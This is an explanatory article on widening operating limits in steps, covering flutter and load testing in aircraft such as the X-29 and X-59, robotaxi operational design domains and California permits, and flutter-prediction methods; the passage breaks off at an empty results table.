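# Widening operating limits step by step, from flight testing to robotaxis and AI agents

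## What are operating envelopes, and why are they widened in steps?

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a system is allowed to operate. For an aircraft, these are mostly speeds, altitudes and loads. For a driverless taxi, they are streets, speed limits, weather and hours of the day. Envelope expansion means widening that set in planned steps, each supported by evidence gathered beforehand. Flight-test teams began working this way in the 1930s, and robotaxi companies have expanded in a similar way to new cities, faster roads and worse weather. Developers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, now face a related choice about how much agents may do without a person approving each action.

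### The flight envelope

The envelope that pilots speak of "opening up" is a diagram with speed on the horizontal axis and load factor on the vertical, according to Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure*, an article for people who build their own aircraft. The load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. In straight and level flight, lift equals weight, so the load factor is 1. In a level turn, the wings must both hold the aircraft up and turn it, so the load factor rises to one divided by the cosine of the bank angle. *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, an Embry-Riddle textbook chapter, shows that a 60-degree bank therefore doubles the load on the wings.

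The left-hand edge of the diagram marks the stall, where the wings can no longer produce the lift the manoeuvre requires. The edge is curved because the stalling speed grows with the square root of the load factor. An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in level flight stalls at about 158 knots at a load factor of 2.5 (2.5 g, in pilots' shorthand).

The limit load forms the top edge of the envelope. The US strength rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Loads* (2010), defines it as the greatest load expected in service. For an airliner, the limit must be at least 2.5 g and need not exceed 3.8 g, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). The same rule sets a smaller limit for downward loads, which forms the bottom edge. Designers must make the structure strong enough to survive at least 1.5 times the limit load.

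The stall curve meets the top edge at the manoeuvring speed. *By The Book*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, explains that below this speed a light aircraft will stall before it reaches 3.8 g, however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. At higher speeds, the pilot can overload the wings.

The right-hand edge is the design dive speed, the highest speed for which designers must prove the structure, and it lies well above any planned flying speed. Under the current US rule, in eCFR's *Design airspeeds*, the designer of an airliner can set the cruising speed at no more than 80 percent of the dive speed. Alternatively, the designer can calculate the margin between the two speeds from a hypothetical upset, in which the aircraft is disturbed at cruising speed, flies for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, and is then pulled up at 1.5 g. The margin must cover the speed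 gained in that dive and also allow for gusts, faulty instruments and small differences between airframes. One of the main dangers near this edge is flutter, a self-feeding vibration of the structure in the airflow that can destroy an aircraft within seconds.

### The operational design domain

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them. Its counterpart to the flight envelope is the operational design domain (ODD), the places, roads, speeds, weather and times its makers designed it for. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) summarises how SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the ODD. A Level 4 system drives itself inside a limited ODD and must be able to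 bring the vehicle to a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside, when it cannot continue. A Level 5 system would drive on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

On September 30, 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued permits to two robotaxi companies, each with its own ODD (California DMV, 2021). Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, could run a commercial service on surface streets in designated parts of San Francisco, at up to 30 miles per hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., in conditions no worse than light rain and light fog. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, could operate in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, in rain and light fog.

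The terms ADS and ODD don't specify whether a human is in the car to take over. An ADS can do all the driving while a trained specialist sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. In rider-only operation, the software's task is much the same, but no specialist is in the vehicle to catch its mistakes. When the CPUC, California's utilities commission, later allowed Cruise to carry the public without a safety driver, it kept the same 30-mile-per-hour and night-time limits and approved only 30 cars.

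Such descriptions have since become part of international regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examines a draft UN rule that requires manufacturers to state a system's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users it may encounter. A UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for such systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

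An ODD is harder to draw than a flight envelope. Two numbers fix a point on the pilot's diagram, and the point is clearly inside the envelope or outside it. An ODD is a list of conditions, and such lists leave some out. Felske and colleagues describe a technical standard, ASAM OpenODD, that offers two ways to treat the omissions. A restrictive definition excludes all conditions its author left out, and a permissive one includes them. The choice matters a good deal for roadworks, floods, parades and anything else the author didn't think to list. The California DMV's approval of Waymo's driverless cars is close to the permissive extreme. By the end of 2025 it covered all hours, all speeds and "all rain, fog, and other conditions" across a long list of cities.

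### Why the edge is uncertain

If engineers could calculate exactly where safe operation ends, they could set the envelope in advance and stay inside it. Early aviation had no such calculation for flutter, a vibration that can shake an aircraft's structure apart, and no formal test for it. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995), a NASA history, describes how pilots usually flew the aircraft to its maximum speed and observed whether the structure stayed stable. By the 1930s, wings were thinner and aircraft faster, and the speeds pilots wanted were getting closer to the speeds at which flutter began.

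von Schlippe (1936), in *The Question of Spontaneous Wing Oscillations*, set out the problem from inside the German manufacturer Junkers, in a paper he wrote in February 1935. Theory could tell a designer what helped, such as a wing that resists twisting. It could not give the critical speed of a finished aircraft, which has too many unknown ways of vibrating. So engineers hung the aircraft on elastic supports, shook it with an off-centre rotating weight, noted the frequencies at which it resonated and put them into a formula:

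v = tν / ω

Here v is the critical speed, t is the width of the wing from front to back, ν is the measured frequency, and ω is an empirical factor that ranged from 0.89 to 1.15 for wings. That spread alone makes the answer doubtful, because the same ground measurement can give critical speeds that differ by almost 30 percent.

German rules allowed for this uncertainty by limiting aircraft to 75 percent of their estimated critical speed. Many new designs could not meet that limit and had to be test-flown at one and a half times their level speed, which took them in a single jump to speeds where the estimate was least reliable. Von Schlippe thought even a successful test proved little, because flutter might appear only at a certain engine speed or in a certain gust, so the pilot had to cover the whole speed range in varied conditions.

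His alternative was to shake the aircraft in flight with a controlled force and to raise the speed "from stage to stage". At each stage the crew ran through the range of shaking frequencies and recorded how far the structure moved. The movement grows steeply near the critical speed, so a curve of movement against speed can be used to estimate that speed before the aircraft reaches it. Von Schlippe compared this to finding the load at which a thin bar buckles without breaking it, by loading the bar slightly off-centre, watching how fast the bend grows, and working out where the curve is heading.

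In a wind tunnel test of a model wing 60 centimetres long, the curve indicated that flutter would begin at 24 metres per second, and it did. For a Junkers Ju 86 with the balance weights removed from its rudders, the curve indicated flutter at a speed where the crew of an earlier flight had encountered it by accident. With the weights back on, the test pilot reached 400 kilometres per hour without a sustained rise in the curve.

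Kehoe counts this work as the first formal flight flutter test. German engineers used the method successfully on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered during a test flight and crashed. The probable causes were equipment too weak to shake the structure properly and instruments too poor to record its response. A build-up, which means starting in conditions expected to be safe and moving towards riskier ones in small steps, protects the crew only if they can tell when they are getting close to the limit.

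Driving software is hard to verify for a different reason. An ADS uses neural networks to recognise its surroundings, and Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that such networks always have some shortcomings. An engineer cannot correct a misread image by finding and repairing a faulty line of code. Test results are therefore statistics, and they hold only for the mix of conditions in the test. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that correctly identifies 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 percent in a test with mostly cats and 86 percent in one with mostly dogs, but a customer in Germany would see 90.7 percent, given the country's actual ratio of dogs to cats. A simulation of city traffic can mislead in the same way if it includes too few roadworks, which is one reason to want more than simulation. Autonomous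 Vehicle International reports that manufacturers seeking approval under the new UN rules must also provide evidence from test tracks and real roads.

### What the steps buy

Suppose engineers predict that an aircraft will flutter at 500 knots, but it actually flutters at 440. A pilot who goes straight to 480, below the predicted speed, ends up 40 knots past the true limit. A team that moves up 10 knots at a time can be no more than 10 knots past it when it discovers the error. The team may not pass the limit at all if it sees vibrations dying away more slowly at 420 and 430 and stops the test. Small steps therefore cap the overshoot and give the team repeated chances to replace the prediction with a measurement. The second benefit depends on a warning sign that appears early enough to act on. Kehoe cautions that stability can be lost within a few knots, and how far flight data can warn of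 flutter in advance remains a difficult question.

A robotaxi's limits often can't be raised in small steps, the way a test aircraft's speed can be raised 10 knots at a time, because a change such as moving from city streets to freeways is too large. A staged opening works mainly by keeping exposure low while the operator learns. If a flaw appears once in 100,000 miles, thirty cars that each drive 100 miles a night will run into it about once a month, which leaves time to investigate and fix it, while three thousand cars will run into it three times a night. Low speeds also help, since a car at 65 miles per hour carries nearly five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 30. This is why robotaxi companies have tended to open a city in stages, with specialists on board before riders travel alone.

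Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures have had their effect. A pilot who stays below manoeuvring speed can still meet a gust strong enough to overload the wing, and an ADS that has passed every test will still misread something eventually. Envelope expansion cannot remove this risk, but it can keep a wrong estimate of it from causing a lot of harm at once.

### Capability, demonstration and permission

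When people say that an aircraft or a car "can" do something, they may mean that it is able to do it, that someone has shown it doing it, or that the rules allow it. Much of the confusion over new technology comes from mixing up these meanings.

Aviation deliberately leaves a margin between what an aircraft is permitted to do and what tests have demonstrated, and another between what tests have demonstrated and what the aircraft can actually do. If test pilots have flown a light aircraft to a dive speed of 200 knots, its owner gets a never-exceed speed of 180, because the permitted maximum is 90 percent of the test limit, according to Kitplanes. The aircraft would break up at some speed above 200, which ideally nobody ever reaches. For airliners, the US flutter rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires crews to fly every new design up to a demonstrated dive speed and show that vibrations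 die away properly at all speeds on the way.

The nesting is looser for road vehicles. California's 2021 permits required a manufacturer to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe, so manufacturers largely judged safety for themselves. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that under stricter rules approved in April 2026, companies must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and companies must also provide a structured argument for safety. A draft by the California DMV (2025) specified that the miles with a driver must come from throughout the intended ODD, which at least stops a company from collecting them all on its easiest streets. But a flaw that turns up on average once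 in 100,000 miles has about a 60 percent chance of never appearing in 50,000 miles of testing.

A company can also have permission to operate in a much larger area than it serves. In November 2025 California cleared Waymo to operate in the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, but the company had not announced a timetable for serving the new territory, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

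A year later, on November 11, 2026, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several of them had driven into a construction zone (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The cars had not become less capable, since they were already weak around roadworks when the permit covered all speeds and conditions. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply, but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The ban will stay until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the fault.

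## How does a flight-test team work outward from one test point to the next?

A test point is one planned combination of speed, altitude, load and manoeuvre at which a flight-test team collects data. A programme can have thousands of them. *X-29A Aircraft Structural Loads Flight Testing* (Sims, McCrosson and colleagues, 1989) reports that engineers catalogued 3,086 manoeuvres over 242 flights of the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, in the 1980s. The order matters because each point depends on evidence from milder ones, and the mildest depend on ground tests made before the first flight.

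### Tests on the ground

NASA's X-59, which Lockheed Martin built to fly faster than sound with a quiet thump instead of a boom, went through about two years of structural tests before anyone started its engine. Engineers began in early 2022 with a proof test, which checks that the airframe can bear the forces it will meet in flight (NASA, 2024). In 2023 they attached shakers and recorded how the structure vibrated, much as von Schlippe's colleagues had done with a rotating weight in the 1930s. In 2024 they had a computer move the ailerons, flaps and rudder while the aircraft stood still. They did this because the sensors on a computer-controlled aircraft can pick up a structural vibration, and the control system can respond in a way that makes it worse.

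Engineers also use these tests to correct the models that predict each flight. The X-29 team pushed and pulled on its aircraft with 45 hydraulic jacks and found that the wingtip twisted 6 percent more than predicted. This discrepancy mattered more than it would on most aircraft because a forward-swept wing tends to twist its leading edge upwards under load, which creates more lift and therefore more load. At the highest dynamic pressure in the design, the engineers expected this flexing to make the wing's lift increase with angle of attack about 1.6 times as fast as a rigid wing's.

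How hard a US military aircraft may be flown at first depends on how much of this work its team has done. A joint Air Force and Navy bulletin, AFLCMC's *Joint USAF/USN Methodology to Establish the Aircraft Allowable Load Limit* (2022), sets a cap as a percentage of limit load. Its main cases are these:

| Strength test before flight | Live monitoring of loads | Highest initial load (% of limit load) |
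|---|---|---|
| None | No | 40 |
| Proof test of another aircraft of the type, at limit load | Yes | 60 |
| Test of a spare airframe to 150% of limit load | No | 64 |
| Test of a spare airframe to 150% of limit load | Yes | 80 |
| Proof test of this aircraft, at limit load | Yes | 80 |

The 40 percent figure comes from statistics on airframes that broke unexpectedly in ground tests. For a spare airframe that survived a load of 150 percent, the bulletin divides by the usual safety factor of 1.5 to get 100 percent. It multiplies that by 0.8 because nobody has yet checked the predicted loads in flight, and by 0.8 again if nobody will be watching the loads live, which leaves 64 percent.

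These reductions are large because errors compound. In the bulletin's example calculations, a 20 percent error in the loads makes structural failure roughly 30 to 300 times as likely, and a 15 percent error in the strength makes it 10 to 100 times as likely. Both errors together make it about 300 to 24,000 times as likely.

### Speed, altitude and dynamic pressure

Speed and altitude combine in the dynamic pressure, a measure of how hard the oncoming air can push on the aircraft:

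q = ½ρV²

Here q is the dynamic pressure, ρ is the density of the air and V is the aircraft's speed through it. Doubling the speed quadruples the dynamic pressure, and climbing at a constant speed reduces it because the air gets thinner.

In April 2026 the X-59 reached 43,000 feet and 627 miles per hour, according to NASA (2026). That was about Mach 0.95, or 95 percent of the local speed of sound. In a standard atmosphere the air at that height has a density of 0.261 kilograms per cubic metre, and 627 miles per hour is 280.3 metres per second, so:

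q = ½ × 0.261 × 280.3² ≈ 10,300 pascals, or 10.3 kilopascals

Now suppose the pilot flew at Mach 0.95 at 10,000 feet. The air there is about three and a half times as dense. It is also warmer, so sound travels faster and Mach 0.95 corresponds to 312 metres per second:

q = ½ × 0.905 × 312² ≈ 44,000 pascals, or 44 kilopascals

At the same Mach number, the air at 10,000 feet pushes more than four times as hard. To keep the dynamic pressure at 10.3 kilopascals there, the pilot would have to slow to about 337 miles per hour, less than half the speed of sound.

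A flight-test team needs to explore both dynamic pressure and Mach number. Dynamic pressure largely determines the size of the air loads. Mach number changes their pattern, because shock waves form on the wing near the speed of sound and move the lift backwards. Kehoe describes the region around Mach 1 as the most critical for flutter, and counts 21 cases between 1947 and 1956 in which control surfaces began to vibrate there.

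If a team raised Mach number and dynamic pressure at once and something odd happened, it would struggle to find the cause. Changing altitude helps separate the two. Descending at a constant Mach number raises only the dynamic pressure, and speeding up while climbing can raise the Mach number while dynamic pressure stays constant. *Advanced Aeroservoelastic Testing and Data Analysis* (1995), proceedings from the NATO research group AGARD, describes teams expanding the envelope step by step in both Mach number and airspeed.

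Load factor comes after speed and altitude. The X-29 team first cleared each condition in steady flight at 1 g, while the pilot tapped the controls and moved the nose up and down at a range of frequencies. The pilot then tried sideslips, rolls and wind-up turns, which slowly tighten as the load factor climbs. The X-59's pilots fly similar manoeuvres, which NASA lists as gentle banks from side to side, a "rollercoaster" of pitching up and down, and deliberate shaking of the structure to check its margin from flutter.

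The team had to repeat this work for each mode of the X-29's control software, including a backup mode, because the modes moved the control surfaces differently. The whole programme stayed below Mach 0.6 until a software update improved the backup mode.

### Raising the load in steps

The X-29's designers set its limit at 8 g below the speed of sound and 6.5 g above it. A manufacturer would normally test a spare airframe to 150 percent of limit load, but there was no spare X-29. The engineers had to test the aircraft that would fly, so they loaded it to only 100 percent in the proof test and capped flights at 80 percent, or 6.4 g and 5.2 g.

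The first turns generally went to 4 g at subsonic speeds and 3 g at supersonic speeds, or 50 and 46 percent of the design limits. After landing, engineers plotted about 80 measurements for each manoeuvre and extended the load curves to the next step. They then cleared the aircraft in several steps towards 80 percent, stopping earlier where the wing reached its maximum permitted angle or began to shake in separated air. For hard rolls, where the limit was lower, the steps were 3, 4 and 5 g.

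To find out why measured and predicted loads differed, Sims and colleagues calculated the loads twice, once from the simulated motion of the aircraft and once from the motion recorded in flight. The simulator could have predicted the wrong motion, or the load model could have calculated the wrong loads from that motion. The second calculation used the recorded motion, so any remaining error had to come from the load model.

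In one comparison, at Mach 0.9 and 10,000 feet, the calculation from the recorded motion somewhat underestimated how fast the wing loads grew. The calculation from the simulator overestimated the loads so much that the wing seemed likely to reach its permitted load well before 6.4 g. A team that looked only at the simulator-based calculation would have missed the underestimate and concluded that the whole prediction method erred on the safe side.

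Agreement was worse for the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing. The engineers raised the canards' permitted loads during the programme. Raising a limit defeats its purpose unless there is independent evidence that the structure can take the extra load. In this case, the designers had sized the canards for stiffness, which left them with strength to spare.

The team also had to recheck loads it had already cleared when the software changed. One update changed how the wing flaps and canards worked together. The airframe was the same, but the earlier measurements had been taken with the control surfaces moving differently. The engineers therefore predicted the new loads, flew first to 5.5 g and then worked back up to 6.4 g. They eventually cleared nearly the whole subsonic envelope again.

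### Live monitoring and the decision to continue

During a test flight, sensors on the aircraft send measurements by radio to a control room. Kehoe writes that in flutter tests, computers there estimate how fast each vibration dies away, and engineers extend the trend to the next speed. The test director, who talks to the pilot, uses this information to decide whether to continue.

The X-29's control room had five structures engineers. One screen plotted bending against twisting for each part of the aircraft. A red dot showed the current load inside two outlines, which generally marked 80 and 100 percent of the design limit. The pilot had to keep the dot inside the inner outline. Some corners of the outlines were cut off because a wing that is twisting hard can bear less bending. A simple list of maximum values would not have shown this.

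The team agreed on the limits in the outlines before takeoff, when nobody was under pressure to finish the flight. They stop the manoeuvre if a load reaches its limit. They also stop it if a trend surprises them, such as a vibration that suddenly starts to die away more slowly, even if every reading is still within limits. If the radio signal is lost, they stop the test because the engineers can no longer see the readings they need to clear the test point. NASA's task list for the X-57, an experimental electric aircraft, included "go/no-go" instrumentation, meaning sensors that have to work for a flight to proceed.

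A team can also have to stop when the measurements don't match the model, even if no limit is near. Under AFLCMC's bulletin, engineers compare the loads with predictions for the conditions the pilot actually flew, and the team may move to the next increment only when the current one meets criteria approved in advance. For the Air Force, the programme office and the test organisation both approve those criteria, so the engineers in the control room cannot relax them during a flight.

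By custom, stopping takes less authority than continuing. The pilot or an engineer watching a safety measurement can call a halt, while the test director has to clear the next point. This means a false alarm can delay testing, as it did on the X-59's second flight, on March 20, 2026. The flight was meant to last an hour, but pilot Jim Less saw a warning light and landed after nine minutes, according to Aviation Week's *NASA’s X-59 Returns To Flight After False Positive Cockpit Warning* (2026). The aircraft was fine, and technicians traced the warning to incorrectly installed instrumentation. The delay was six days, which is minor compared with losing a one-of-a-kind aircraft.

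Much of the judgement happens between flights. The X-29 was reliable enough to fly several times in a day, but it averaged about two flights a week because the engineers needed time to analyse the data and plan the next flight. The X-59 team compares flight data with simulated predictions during each flight and reviews them again afterwards. NASA (2026) reports close agreement on handling, stability and loads over the first 25 flights, but gives no figures. The reviews also led the team to make small changes to the control software and remove nuisance alerts that the aircraft's systems had treated as cautions.

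Larger steps need a more formal review. A NASA Flight Readiness Review board examined the X-59 well over a year before it flew, as part of a series of safety reviews (AIN, *NASA Completes Initial Review Toward X-59 Supersonic Flight*, 2024). The team reviewed its progress again in late May 2026, before the first supersonic flights (NASA, 2026).

### The margin beyond the edge

An aircraft may still be safe one knot beyond a cleared test point. The US flutter rule for airliners, 14 CFR 25.629, requires designers to show that the aircraft is free from flutter at speeds up to 15 percent above its design dive speed.

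The 15 percent applies to equivalent airspeed, the speed at sea level that would produce the same dynamic pressure. If the dive speed is 400 knots, the designers must show that the aircraft is free from flutter up to 460. Because dynamic pressure rises with the square of speed, the air pushes 32 percent harder at 460 knots than at 400.

Designers have to add the margin both by increasing speed at a constant altitude and by increasing dynamic pressure at a constant Mach number. At Mach 0.9 and 30,000 feet, for example, the second calculation is equivalent to descending to about 23,700 feet while staying at Mach 0.9. A design could pass one check and fail the other, for the same reason that test teams vary speed and altitude separately.

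Designers use calculations, supported by ground and wind-tunnel tests, to cover the extra 15 percent, which crews do not fly. Flight data from lower speeds show whether those calculations can be trusted. The rule also forbids a large and rapid loss of stability as the aircraft approaches its dive speed, so a safe flight is not enough to pass a design that is close to a sudden change in stability.

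The rule applies to airliners. The X-59 is a research aircraft, and its team is establishing a margin through test flights. NASA wants to fly it over towns at Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet. Aviation Week reported in the spring that the team planned to clear the aircraft to Mach 1.5 and 60,000 feet first, and by June NASA listed its maximum speed as Mach 1.6.

### The X-59's first year

The X-59's first flight was a systems check at low speed with the landing gear down. It lasted 67 minutes, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026). The aircraft then spent the winter in maintenance. After nine flights it had flown for only ten hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026), but had almost reached the speed of sound.

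The X-59 passed Mach 1 on June 5, 2026, when its cockpit display read Mach 1.077, according to NASA's *Quesst* page. A week after its first supersonic flight, it reached the speed and altitude it needs for its mission (NASA, 2026). *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) gives the latest totals. Boom's XB-1, a smaller private demonstrator, went supersonic in January 2025, on its twelfth flight.

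| Date | Flight | Speed | Altitude (feet) | Dynamic pressure (kPa) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | 1 | 230 mph | 12,000 | 4.5 | AIN |
| March 20, 2026 | 2 | Ended after nine minutes | – | – | Aviation Week |
| March 26 | 3 | 334 mph | over 13,000 | 9.2 | Aviation Week |
| March 27 | 4 | 384 mph | 20,000 | 9.6 | Aviation Week |
| April 10 and 14 | 8 and 9 | up to Mach 0.95 | 43,000 | 10.3 | NASA |
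| June 5 | – | Mach 1.077 | about 43,000 (planned) | 13.2 | NASA, NASA |
| June 12 | – | Mach 1.4 | 55,000 | 12.5 | NASA |
| August 21 | 25 | Mach 1.2 | 49,000 | 12.3 | NASA |
| By late October | 41 flights in total | up to Mach 1.53 | over 56,000 | – | Ryan |

The dynamic pressures are estimates for a standard atmosphere. They ignore wind and assume that the aircraft reached the listed speed and altitude together.

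Some of these steps were less bold than the increases in speed suggest. The aircraft went from about Mach 1.1 on June 5 to Mach 1.4 on June 12, but it also climbed into thinner air, so the dynamic pressure probably fell slightly. Between March 27 and June 12, the Mach number rose from about 0.54 to 1.4, while the dynamic pressure rose by only about 30 percent.

The team also departed from a simple slow-to-fast order. Project manager Cathy Bahm told NASA that the priority was to fly high and fast as soon as possible, because that was the riskier part of the envelope. The team could then fly lower and slower while engineers worked through the findings. In May the pilots made passes 500 feet above the runway to check the air-data sensors, and the team planned to repeat some earlier tests with strain gauges to measure the forces on the aircraft. This order reveals problems while there is still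 time to fix them, but it relies on the early fast flights being mild in other respects, such as dynamic pressure and load factor.

NASA took ownership of the X-59 on November 18, 2026, and is still expanding its envelope. By late October, the aircraft had not reached the planned Mach 1.6 and 60,000 feet, but it had already exceeded the speed and altitude it needs for flights over towns. The team is now preparing to measure its sound, which the sonic booms of chase aircraft have so far drowned out.

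## How well can flight data predict danger at the next speed?

Flight data can predict flutter fairly accurately when an aircraft is already close to it, but data from far below the dangerous speed often reveal little. Flight-test teams want to know where the limit is before they get near it, so engineers have spent decades looking for an earlier warning.

### How two vibrations become flutter

An aircraft's structure has several natural patterns of vibration, called modes, each with its own frequency. In a bending mode the wing flaps up and down, and in a torsion mode it twists back and forth about its length. At low speeds the air damps both. For example, a wing moving upwards meets the air at a smaller angle, so it loses some lift and its upward motion slows.

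As the aircraft speeds up, the air loads shift the two frequencies, usually towards each other, and the modes can start to move together. The wing may then twist nose-up while rising, which adds lift, and nose-down while falling, which reduces it. The air therefore pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving, and the wing gains a little energy from the airflow in each cycle.

The extra lift from a given twist rises with the square of the speed. The damping force rises only in proportion to the speed, because a wing moving up at one metre per second changes the angle of the oncoming air less when the aircraft is flying faster. At a high enough speed, the extra lift adds more energy than the damping can absorb, and the vibration grows until it settles at a steady size or breaks the structure, as Kitplanes explains.

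### Measuring damping in flight

The simplest way to measure damping is to shake the structure, stop, and watch the vibration die away. Engineers compare the heights of two successive peaks, x₁ and x₂:

ζ ≈ ln(x₁ / x₂) / 2π

Here ζ is the damping ratio, usually given as a percentage. Each peak is 69 percent as high as the one before when ζ is 6 percent, and 83 percent as high when ζ is 3 percent. At zero, the peaks stop shrinking and flutter begins.

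On a real aircraft, several modes vibrate at once and turbulence adds noise to the measurements. Test teams therefore often shake the aircraft in sweeps across a range of frequencies, as von Schlippe's crews did, and use control-room computers to separate the modes. This takes a lot of flying, and the F-14 fighter needed 489 sweeps, according to Kehoe.

The shaking also has to be strong enough. Kehoe describes a 1950s test in which rudder pulses did not set off flutter, but small rockets on the structure later did, at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986, the Transavia PL-12 light aircraft passed flutter tests that used control pulses and ordinary turbulence, but on a later flight in rough weather its rudder and tail boom shook violently. Weak shaking also scatters the damping estimates. On an F-16XL, natural turbulence excited only one vibration mode well and gave lower damping values than a purpose-built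 shaker. Underestimating damping is a cautious error, but scatter makes a trend harder to see.

### Extrapolating to zero

Suppose a team measures damping of 6.0, 5.5, 4.5 and 3.0 percent at 300, 325, 350 and 375 knots. The simplest prediction draws a straight line through two of these points and finds where it reaches zero. With only the first two, damping is falling by 0.5 points every 25 knots, so the remaining 5.5 points should last another 275 knots:

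325 + 25 × (5.5 / 0.5) = 600 knots

By the last two points, damping is falling three times as fast:

375 + 25 × (3.0 / 1.5) = 425 knots

All four points lie on a curve that bends downwards. If n is the number of 25-knot steps above 300, the curve is:

ζ = 6 − 0.25n − 0.25n²

It reaches zero at n ≈ 4.42, or about 411 knots. The aircraft has flown only 50 knots faster than it had at the first prediction, but the estimated limit has dropped by almost 190 knots.

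Small measurement errors make the early prediction even worse. A reading of 5.8 percent at 325 knots would have put the first prediction at 1,050 knots, and a reading of 5.2 percent would have put it at about 488. The same error at 375 knots would only move the second prediction between about 413 and 444 knots. Data taken far below the flutter speed are weak evidence because the line must be extended a long way, and because the coupling that will cause flutter may have barely begun.

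Extrapolation can work when damping falls gradually. Kehoe describes a KC-135 tanker with winglets on which two vibration modes, at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles per second, coupled and lost damping slowly enough for the team to stop in time. Teams can rarely check such predictions in flight, but the pilot of an F-16 carrying bombs, missiles and fuel tanks could safely fly to the point of zero damping because the aircraft's vibration stayed limited in size. Straight-line extrapolation had closely predicted the speed at which damping reached zero.

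Other aircraft give less warning. *Application Research of Zimmerman-Weissenburger-Yang Method for Predicting Flutter Boundary* (Yang, 2018) distinguishes explosive flutter from moderate flutter and from a "hump" type with small damping. In explosive flutter, damping can keep rising until just before the limit and then collapse. A line through the earlier points would slope upwards and not reach zero at any higher speed.

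### The flutter margin

In 1964, the engineers Norman Zimmerman and Jason Weissenburger proposed extrapolating a different quantity, the flutter margin, which combines the frequencies and damping of two modes. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, gives the formula as:

F = [(ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + (β₂² − β₁²)/2]² + 4β₁β₂[(ω₂² + ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₂ + β₁)/2)²] − [((β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁)) × (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₂ + β₁)/2)²]²

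Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the frequencies of the two modes, and β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which their vibrations die away. F is positive while both modes are stable and falls to zero if either decay rate does.

The formula comes from Routh's criterion, a mathematical test of whether a system's vibrations will die away or grow. The test uses the coefficients of the system's characteristic equation, and in simple flutter theory these change smoothly with dynamic pressure. The damping values are part of the equation's solutions, which can change abruptly when two frequencies come together. The theory therefore gives F a simple dependence on the dynamic pressure q:

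F = f₀ + f₁q + f₂q²

A team measures F at three or more dynamic pressures, fits the curve and finds where it reaches zero.

The margin can also fall before damping does. When two modes have equal, light damping, F is roughly the square of (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2, so it mainly measures the gap between their frequencies. If the modes move from 10 and 16 cycles per second to 11 and 15, the margin falls by more than half, even if their damping has not changed.

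*Application of Zimmerman Flutter-Margin Criterion to a Wind-Tunnel Model* (Bennett, 1982) found that the flutter margin varied almost linearly with dynamic pressure, which makes extrapolation easier. But the method assumes, in its original form, that only two modes are involved, and it needs accurate frequencies and damping for both.

### Adding a model

Lind and his NASA colleague Martin Brenner developed the flutterometer, a computer program that starts with a mathematical model of the aircraft instead of relying on a trend. It uses flight data to estimate how wrong the model could be.

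At each test point, engineers shake the aircraft and compare its response with the model's. The program widens the error bounds on the model's stiffness, damping, air forces and sensors until the measured response falls within the range of responses those bounds allow. It then calculates the lowest speed at which any version of the model within those bounds would flutter.

*Flight Testing with the Flutterometer* (Lind, 2003) describes one such calculation for a small experimental wing. To account for the data at Mach 0.60 and 20,000 feet, the program had to allow for errors of 4 percent in stiffness, 2 percent in the air forces and 73 percent in structural damping. The small errors in stiffness and air forces mattered most. The model alone predicted flutter at 445 knots, and the worst case within those error bounds was 405 knots.

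This gives the team a prediction after a single test point, when there is no trend to extrapolate. In 1999, Tech Briefs, a NASA technology magazine, described a simulated test of an F/A-18 fighter in which the program's predictions stayed below the true limit, although its model had 10 percent errors in stiffness and left out the weight of burned fuel. However, the result is a worst case only for the kinds of error the bounds describe. A new effect at higher speed, such as a shock wave on the wing, could put the real aircraft outside those bounds.

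### The Aerostructures Test Wing

Teams rarely fly close enough to flutter to check their predictions, so NASA built a wing that it intended to destroy in flight. The Aerostructures Test Wing was 18 inches long, weighed 2.66 pounds and had a boom at its tip. NASA made it from foam, fibreglass and carbon fibre so that the pieces would not damage the F-15 that carried it. Six patches of piezoelectric material, which changes shape when a voltage is applied, shook the wing in flight.

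Even this simple wing was hard to model. Engineers abandoned the flutterometer's first computer model because tiny changes in mass produced large changes in the predicted flutter speed. They built another that used frequencies and vibration patterns measured on the ground.

NASA flew the wing in its final form four times in April 2001. Its bending mode was hard to detect, and only 15 of the 21 test points gave usable damping estimates. Lind, Voracek and colleagues, in *A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer*, report how the two main predictions developed:

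| Flight | Fastest test point (knots) | Prediction from damping (knots) | Flutterometer prediction (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
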